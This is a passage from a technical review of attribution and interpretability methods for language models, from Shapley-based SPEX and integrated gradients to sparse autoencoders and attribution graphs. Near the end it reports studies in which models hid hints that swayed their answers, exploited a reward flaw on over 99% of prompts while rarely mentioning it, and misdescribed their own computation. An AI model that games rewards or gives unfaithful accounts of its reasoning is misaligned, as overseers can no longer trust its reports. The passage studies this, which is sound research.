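In one test, the model had to answer a question from 128 sentences, three of which people had marked as necessary. SPEX ranked the interaction among those three sentences as the most important three-way interaction. Kang and colleagues also examined a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the largest negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those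 two words and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This interpretation is plausible but rests on one example, and Kang and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such results. They also note that SPEX can fail when a model's behaviour is not sparse.

### Boosted trees fitted to masked prompts

ProxySPEX adds a third assumption, that when a group of features interacts, some smaller groups within it usually matter too. If "never", "fails" and "impress" interact, at least some of the pairs and single words should also matter. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. For each group with a large coefficient, they removed one feature at a time, and the smaller group that remained also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time.

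This pattern suits gradient-boosted trees. A tree chooses one test at a time, so it finds an interaction more easily if the first feature already makes some difference by itself. The procedure has four steps:

1. Mask random sets of features and run the language model on each masked prompt.
2. Train a gradient-boosted ensemble to predict the outputs from the list of features present.
3. Calculate the ensemble's Fourier coefficients directly from its trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks above.
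4. Re-estimate those coefficients with a regression on the original outputs if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

The trees also make it easy to calculate Shapley values and other scores without further calls to the language model. ProxySHAP, described earlier, adds a correction for what the trees fail to predict.

Butler and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | Features | Model | Output explained |
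|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT | Logit for "positive" |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Perplexity of the original answer |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | 256–512 words | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Perplexity of the original answer |
| Image captions | 60–85 words and image patches | CLIP | How well the image and caption match, compared with other pairs |

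Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds a text, so it carries the same information as the log-probability per token. The researchers judged each explanation by how well it predicted the outputs for 1,000 new random masks:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat v(S) - v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \bar v\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\hat v$ is the explanation's prediction and $\bar v$ is the average output. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

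On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls, roughly 2,000 for 100 features. The total time fell less, by a factor of about three for DistilBERT and five for CLIP, because training the trees also takes time. Removing the features that ProxySPEX ranked highest also changed the output more than removing those the LASSO ranked highest. With the same limited number of calls, SPEX beat the LASSO on this test only for the film reviews.

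The advantage over the LASSO is good evidence that interactions matter in these models. But two of the models do not generate text, and the other two are small compared with the leading systems of 2026. The test also depends on the mask. A high $R^2$ means the explanation predicts what the model does when about half of the prompt is masked, and such prompts are rare in ordinary use of the Llama models.

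For 100 sentences, the methods compare as follows under the assumptions above, with 2,000 tokens in every call and no savings from caching:

| Method | Calls | GPU time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | 32 seconds | $0.20 |
| FeatureSHAP, sentences merged into eight features | 256 | 82 seconds | $0.51 |
| Sliding window of five sentences | 1,552 | 8 minutes | $3.10 |
| LASSO, with Butler and colleagues' budgets | 1,300–5,300 | 7–28 minutes | $2.70–$10.60 |
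| ProxySPEX | About 2,000 | 11 minutes | $4 |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | 1.8 hours | $40 |

The figures for FeatureSHAP and the sliding window would be higher if the model had to write a new answer for every coalition. Even the $4 explanation costs 2,000 times as much as scoring the answer once, so a company could afford it for a disputed answer but probably not for every answer.

### Why SHAP can have a negative $R^2$

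Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of their main comparison because it had a negative $R^2$ in the earlier experiments with SPEX, meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average output. Exact Shapley values can also produce a negative $R^2$, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the calculation failed.

In the film-review example, SHAP's prediction starts from the 90% probability with neither word and adds 13 points for "never" and −7 for "fails":

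| Words present | Actual | Predicted from Shapley values | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 50.5 |
| never | 24 | 103 | 63.5 |
| fails | 4 | 83 | 43.5 |
| Both | 96 | 96 | 56.5 |
| **$R^2$** | | **−0.93** | **0.03** |

The Shapley values match the model's output exactly for the full and empty coalitions, as efficiency requires, but miss the other two by 79 points each. The best linear fit has the same effects for the two words, 13 and −7, but a lower starting point. Its error is the same size for all four coalitions, so it gives the real review a 56.5% chance of being positive, while the model gives it 96%.

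With more features, random masks are even further from the two coalitions whose outputs SHAP reproduces, the full prompt and the empty one. If each of 100 features has a 50% chance of being present, more than 99% of coalitions contain between 35 and 65 features. The test therefore provides almost no information about the full or empty prompt. It suits the LASSO, which is designed to do well on random masks, better than Shapley values, which are designed to divide the difference between the outputs for the full and empty prompts. Sampling error in the estimated Shapley values can lower their $R^2$ further.

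The negative result shows that Shapley values poorly predict what happens when half of a prompt is removed. But the best linear fit is hardly better in the example, because any method that assigns one number per word leaves out the interaction between words. Adding a term for the pair makes the prediction exact for all four coalitions.

### Different seeds, different words

Sampling methods also need enough model calls to give consistent results across runs. In the University of Chicago dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) repeated Shapley explanations of two BERT classifiers with five random seeds. The table shows the results for restaurant reviews. A rank correlation of 1 means two runs put the words in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

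| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Top-five words shared | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 samples, the explanation took more than 150 times as long as a prediction, yet the five most important words from two runs had only about one word in common. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the instability was already noticeable at 20 tokens. Yang suggests that a few words or short phrases can decide the label, so the estimate depends heavily on which of them appear in the sampled coalitions.

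The overall rank correlation exaggerates the practical problem, because many words have almost no effect and their order hardly matters. The overlap among the top five words is more relevant, and it was also poor. Yang's comparison does not include the paired and tree-based estimators described earlier, which might need fewer calls. But it also leaves out the randomness of a chatbot's answers, because BERT always gives the same output for the same text.

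Yang's solution is amortisation, which the earlier section on costs introduced with FastSHAP. Yang trained a BERT-based network to imitate explanations from permutation sampling, and it then explained a new text in less than 50 milliseconds. On restaurant reviews, its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with those from permutation sampling, compared with 0.51 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples and 0.70 with 8,000. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the network reached only 0.42, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples. A version of FastSHAP adapted to text reached only 0.18 and 0.23 on the two tasks, but memory limits had restricted it to 32 masks per text.

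Yang found that about 5,000 training examples were enough for good results on the reviews. At 184 seconds each, they take about 255 hours to compute on one GPU. The network therefore saves time compared with KernelSHAP at 2,000 samples only after about 27,500 explanations, which could suit a company that classifies large numbers of reviews. The approach is harder to apply to a general chatbot because the important parts of the prompt change with every question, whereas words like "delicious" have a similar effect in most restaurant reviews.

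### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a document from a prompt does not remove what the language model learned in training, which it can still use to answer. Suppose a document states a fact and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 95%. If the fact is new to the model, removing the document might reduce this to 5%, a fall of 2.94 in the log-probability. If the model learned the fact in training, the probability might fall only to 93%, a fall of 0.02 in the log-probability. The document supports the answer equally well in both cases, but its attribution is close to zero in the second.

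Trinh and colleagues studied this effect in July 2026. They trained three existing models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then asked 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with six passages, three from the collection and three from texts left out of this training. They compared attributions from the original and retrained models using ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM, which combines leave-one-out scores with a search through long contexts.

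After the extra training, the scores from the three methods based on the answer's log-probability shifted lower, as the example suggests, while TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. The order of the passages also changed. The two models' rankings scored between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure of agreement that gives most weight to the top of the list. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.33, so some of these results are barely better than chance. Sampling noise may account for part of the disagreement, and so may changes in the model unrelated to the passages.

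Trinh and colleagues then tried to use the scores to identify which passages the model had already learned from. Their best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score cannot distinguish a familiar passage from an irrelevant one, because removing either can leave the answer unchanged.

One criticism of these methods is that they give unfaithful attributions when the prompt repeats what the model already knows. This goes too far if the attributions are meant to measure the text's effect on the model. A model that behaves differently after retraining should get different attributions, and a passage that changes nothing should get zero under the null player property. The criticism is justified when people use the scores to decide which sources support an answer. A system that discards low-scoring documents could throw away the evidence a reader needs to check a correct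 answer. Such a system should compare the answer with the documents directly instead of measuring the effect of removing them.

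## Gradients, internal features and stated reasoning as explanations

The methods in the previous section run a language model again for every altered prompt. Someone with access to the network's weights can instead work backwards through a single calculation, or look for meaningful features inside it. Anyone can also ask the model to explain itself. These alternatives answer different questions:

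| Method | Question it answers | What must be trained first | Computation for one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | How does the difference from a baseline divide among the inputs? | Nothing | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| AttnLRP | How much of the output can be traced back to each input? | Nothing | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Attribution graph | Which internal features led to the output? | A readable substitute for part of the network | About one backward pass per feature in the graph |
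| Stated reasoning | How does the model justify its answer? | Nothing | The extra tokens the model writes |

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. A program computes it in a backward pass, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output back to the inputs. In a language model, the inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and the program sums the results over each token's list. The backward pass covers every token at once and takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so a plain gradient takes about as much computation as two model calls.

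But the gradient describes the model at only one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though moving $x$ from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way along the line, then

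$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The first step uses the fundamental theorem of calculus and the second uses the chain rule. Each term of the sum is one feature's attribution, so the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs.

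Take the earlier model that multiplies two inputs, 2 and 50, and use a baseline of zero for both. At fraction $\alpha$, the gradient is $50\alpha$ for the first input and $2\alpha$ for the second, so

$$\phi_1 = 2\int_0^1 50\alpha\,d\alpha = 50, \qquad \phi_2 = 50\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 50$$

Each input gets 50, half of the output of 100, as with Shapley values. The plain gradients at the input are 50 and 2. A common shortcut multiplies each gradient by its input, which here gives 100 for each input, so the two add up to twice the output.

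In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct one, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding points if the error is too large. In the earlier example, a 32-billion-weight model with 2,000 tokens where one call takes 0.32 seconds, 20 to 300 points take between 13 seconds and about three minutes.

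For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a baseline in which every embedding is zero. Neither this baseline nor the points on the line between it and the input correspond to words, so integrated gradients also depend on the model's behaviour on inputs that were absent from its training. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem also applies to integrated gradients.

### The link to Shapley values

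Shapley values switch each feature from absent to present in one step, whereas integrated gradients increase all features together. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by dividing every feature into $m$ equal pieces and calculating Shapley values with each piece as a player. When there are many pieces, adding them in random order increases all features at nearly the same rate, so the path stays close to the straight line used by integrated gradients. For a smooth function, the attributions approach those of integrated gradients.

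Their example is the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with a baseline of zero. Inputs of 5 and 1 give an output of 216.

| Pieces per feature | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Shapley value) | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| Unlimited (integrated gradients) | 180 | 36 |

The final split is 5 to 1, the same ratio as the inputs. Economists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley value, a rule from 1974 for dividing costs when each participant can demand any amount of a service.

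The two methods can differ much more than this. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. On the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, the first input is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

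They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they instead prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

Integrated gradients are no use for tree ensembles. A tree's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

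### DeepSHAP and relevance propagation

Other methods replace the gradient with a rule for each kind of layer. DeepSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, runs the network on the input and on a baseline, then finds the difference between the two outputs. Working backward from the output, it divides this difference among the inputs to each unit until it reaches the features. With several baselines, it averages the results.

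This is fast, but solving the problem one layer at a time does not generally give the Shapley values of the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a product of three inputs, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. Each input's Shapley value is 1/3. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then multiplies the result by $x_3$, the layer-by-layer method gives 1/2 to $x_3$ and 1/4 to each of the others. If the network multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets the 1/2 instead. The path-dependent definition for trees has the same weakness, since two models with identical outputs can get different attributions.

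Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards, but it divides the output itself, usually a logit, instead of a difference from a baseline. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its central rule, which is that the contributions in every layer must add up to the logit. For a unit $j$ that computes the weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i$ and has relevance $R_j$, input $i$ receives

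$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\,R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to the sum and the unit has a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, need more rules than this. Their attention layers calculate a weight for each earlier token and use the weights to average information from those tokens:

$$o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$$

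Here $v_i$ is the information from token $i$, and the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Both factors depend on the input, so the method has to divide the relevance of each product between them. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) split it equally in *AttnLRP* and note that this is the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. They use a linear approximation for the softmax, the function that makes the weights add up to 1. The approximation's constant term absorbs some of the relevance, so the tokens' scores may not add up exactly to the logit. An earlier version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes no relevance through the softmax.

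A backward pass normally requires storing the results of every layer. AttnLRP can save memory by storing only some of them and recalculating the rest. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, or about one second in the 2,000-token example. Removing each token in turn would take 2,000 calls to the model, or about 11 minutes.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method by replacing tokens in order of importance. If the ranking is right, replacing the most important tokens first should change the output quickly, and replacing the least important first should change it slowly. The score is the area between the two curves. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights:

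| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention combined across layers, weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Attention combined across layers | −0.64 | −3.49 |

Achtibat and colleagues left KernelSHAP out of this comparison because it required too much computation for large language models. On an image network it scored 4.71, compared with 6.19 for AttnLRP and 1.54 for integrated gradients. AttnLRP's developers ran these tests themselves, but later work supports part of the result. In an appendix, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 60 failures of language models on realistic tasks. Altering the tokens that AttnLRP or CP-LRP ranked highest corrected every failure, while plain gradients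 did not always find the right tokens. The two LRP methods performed about equally well, so AttnLRP's extra rules made little difference here.

### Why attention weights are disputed

The attention weights $\lambda_i$ need no computation beyond the prediction, but they can mislead as importance scores because a large weight can multiply a very small value. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the sum, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. The weights also leave out the other layers, which transform each token's information separately and hold much of the network's factual knowledge. And because the weights don't depend on which output the user asks about, they cannot separate evidence for "positive" from evidence for "negative". Palikhe, Yu and colleagues warn in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) that relying on attention alone can be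 misleading.

These objections show that attention weights are not contributions, but the weights can still identify useful words. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven models with their random-selection test, in which a useless explanation wins about 50% of the time. On short film reviews, with all but the selected tokens deleted, attention won more than 50% of the time for six of the seven models, and gradients did so for only two. In one example, attention selected "gorgeous" and "seductive", while gradients selected "a" and "movie".

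### Testing gradient explanations

The most basic test is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers. An explanation of what a network has learned should then change completely. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, which modifies the backward pass, produced pictures that hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. Such pictures mostly show the edges in the image. An explanation can pass this test and still rank the inputs wrongly.

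Basu and Chakraborty's results show how often that happens in language models. They tested 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method in English. When the test deleted text, 18 of the explanations did worse than random tokens, and most of these used gradients. Gradients often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence. Yet gradients also produced the best result in the study, a win rate of 97.2% for a Llama model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The win rate was still 90.1% when the test replaced tokens instead of deleting them. A company that wants to use gradients therefore has to test them on its own model and task.

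People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by how sensible it looks. Basu and Chakraborty measured how closely the highlighted words matched the words that human annotators had marked as reasons, and found almost no correlation between this agreement and the win rate.

The test itself can also favour some methods unfairly. One family of tests keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Suppose that one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15. The rankings and proportions are identical, but the first method keeps 1.8 words on average and the second only 0.9, so the first preserves more of the model's answer. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct this by raising each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen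 so that every method keeps the same share of words:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, $n$ is the number of words and $\pi$ is the share to keep. With this correction, the paper's gradient method did well at finding words whose removal changes the output of Llama and Mistral models. No method was consistently best at finding a small set of words that preserves the output.

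*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental than failing any single test. By its definition, an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model met changes of that kind in training. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe the effects of tiny changes, while people want to know about large ones, such as removing a word. Methods that remove words fail the second unless training included prompts with missing words. The paper proposes training models to support faithful attributions, which would not help anyone who has to explain an existing model.

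### Features inside the network

All the methods so far assign credit to parts of the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know what the network does between input and output. They can start with individual neurons, some of which have a clear theme. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find the neurons that mattered most when Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". One of these neurons responded to texts about cold weather. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron associated with sweets, the model's completion put the bears in a candy store.

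Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if "cold" activates them at (1, 0), "sugar" at (0, 1) and "contract" at (0.7, 0.7). Each neuron responds to two concepts, but the pattern across both neurons still identifies the concept as long as only one is active at a time. Since a typical sentence involves only a few concepts, the network can store many of them this way with little confusion. Researchers call this superposition.

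A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the separate concepts. It describes the activations $h$ of one layer as a sum of directions $d_k$, each multiplied by a strength $f_k$ that is zero or positive, and its training minimises

$$\Bigl\lVert h - b - \sum_k f_k d_k \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

where $b$ is a constant. The first part measures how much information the description loses. The second, like the LASSO penalty in the previous section, favours descriptions that use few directions. In the example, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could mean "contract" with a strength of 1, or "cold" and "sugar" together with strengths of 0.7 each. The total strengths are 1 and 1.4, so the penalty favours "contract". Each direction is called a feature, in a different sense from the input features elsewhere in this text. Researchers, or another language model, name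 it by reading the passages that activate it most.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a great deal of computation before it can help explain a single answer, and each model or layer needs its own. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. OpenAI reported that when the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. The features therefore left out a substantial part of what GPT-4 had learned.

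Naming a feature also does not show how much it matters. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP can rank 116 features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers calculated SHAP values for a linear classifier and a neural network classifier, both built on the features, and compared these values with the effect of changing each feature inside the language model. The correlation between a feature's SHAP importance and the size of its effect was 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the neural network. Neither classifier's SHAP values correlated significantly with the direction of the effect. The linear classifier's weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41, probably because the sign of a linear model's Shapley value depends on the example as well as the weight. Integrated gradients gave almost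 the same results as SHAP.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features still does not explain how one leads to another. Attribution graphs add these connections. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic builds them:

1. Train a network of sparse features to imitate the layers that process each token separately.
2. Run the original model on a prompt and record which features are active.
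3. Hold the attention weights fixed and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors.
4. Calculate these contributions with backward passes, remove the small ones, and group related features by hand.

In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from "Dallas" to features for Texas and then to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Input attribution could show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but it could not credit "Texas", because that word is not in the prompt.

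This intervention is stronger evidence than the graph alone because it changes the original model and checks a prediction about the result. Still, the researchers' own figures show that much remains unexplained. When the substitute layers in a smaller test model ran without error terms, the most probable next token matched the original's in about half of cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The graphs also cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, because the method holds the attention weights fixed.

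### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can write an explanation in plain English using a few hundred tokens. In the 2,000-token example, a 500-token explanation takes about a quarter as many operations as one call, but takes longer because the model produces one token at a time. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the user may already have it.

A model's stated reasoning is easy to read, but the model learned to write it from examples and feedback, and nothing forces it to match the calculation that produced the answer. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, note that it remains unclear whether a model's output follows from the reasoning it presents. For example, the attribution graphs showed that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum while another worked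 out the last digit. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

Researchers can test stated reasoning without looking inside the model by adding a bias to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always (A). This pattern and similar ones lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and offered plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

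Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When the model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

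In a second experiment, a model trained on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both experiments, so the rates may be different today. The experiments also tested influences that require little reasoning. A model can use a hint without writing about it, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the steps.

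Another kind of test removes steps from the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty note that removing almost any text makes the output worse, so a large effect proves little. Using ten recent models on six reasoning tasks, they compared an older test, which uses the raw effect, with their own, which measures whether removing the chosen steps has a larger effect than removing random ones. The two tests disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those disagreements only the older test gave a favourable result. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights answering common-sense questions, the raw score was 0.95 out of 1, but removing the chosen steps had a larger effect than removing random ones in only 19% of comparisons.

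Given these results, stated reasoning has limited use as an explanation. If it shows that the model followed a hint or misread a document, a developer has something worth checking, but if it shows neither, that is only weak evidence that the model did neither.

### Input attribution or the mechanism

Christoph Molnar argues for the older methods in Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*. He thinks mechanistic interpretability "hasn't delivered", especially for people who use language models. He treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Once the user picks a token to explain, Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals apply much as they do to models of tabular data.

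Molnar concedes that the number of model calls is a problem. He estimates that Shapley values need at least a couple of hundred, and explaining each token of a six-token answer to an eight-token prompt produces 48 attributions. When a model's token probabilities are hidden, only changes in the most likely token are visible. His estimate of the calls needed may be too low for long texts, since Yang got unstable rankings from KernelSHAP with 200 samples.

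Even so, his argument is convincing for a user who wants to know which part of a prompt to change. Input attributions refer to words the user can see, and the user can check them by editing those words. They can also expose mistakes that no one was looking for. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients on a model that sorted questions by type, and found that it treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. An attribution graph requires the network's weights, an expensive training run and an expert reader, so most users cannot make one.

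Studying the mechanism is useful because some questions about a model can't be answered in terms of its input. When a model answers from memory, the documents in its prompt receive little attribution, but the internal features involved in recalling the fact may still be visible. Two models can have the same attributions but compute their answers differently, and one of those methods might fail on the next prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their method does not address the interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses. A developer who wants to find out whether a model follows a hidden rule, and to switch that rule off, needs to locate it inside the model.

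In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) find that neither approach yet gives people what they need to challenge a decision. They graded four methods on five levels of evidence, from basic accuracy to predictions confirmed by new experiments. One, CD-T, finds the attention components that matter inside a network. Its developers used it on a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports, and urologists agreed that the highlighted words were medically relevant. But Sanchez and Yu object that the components' meaning is unclear to a doctor because they describe the flow of a calculation, not a clinical reason.

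They make a similar complaint about SPEX. Its combinations of words are hard even for researchers to interpret, and it did not meet their standard that different people should understand an explanation in the same way. Yu, one of the critics, helped develop both methods.

They gave their highest grades to iterative random forests, a method for finding stable interactions in a classical model. In a study of an inherited heart condition, the method suggested five genes and gene interactions, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of them. The inputs were genetic variants that biologists had already named, and each interaction was a simple rule they could test.
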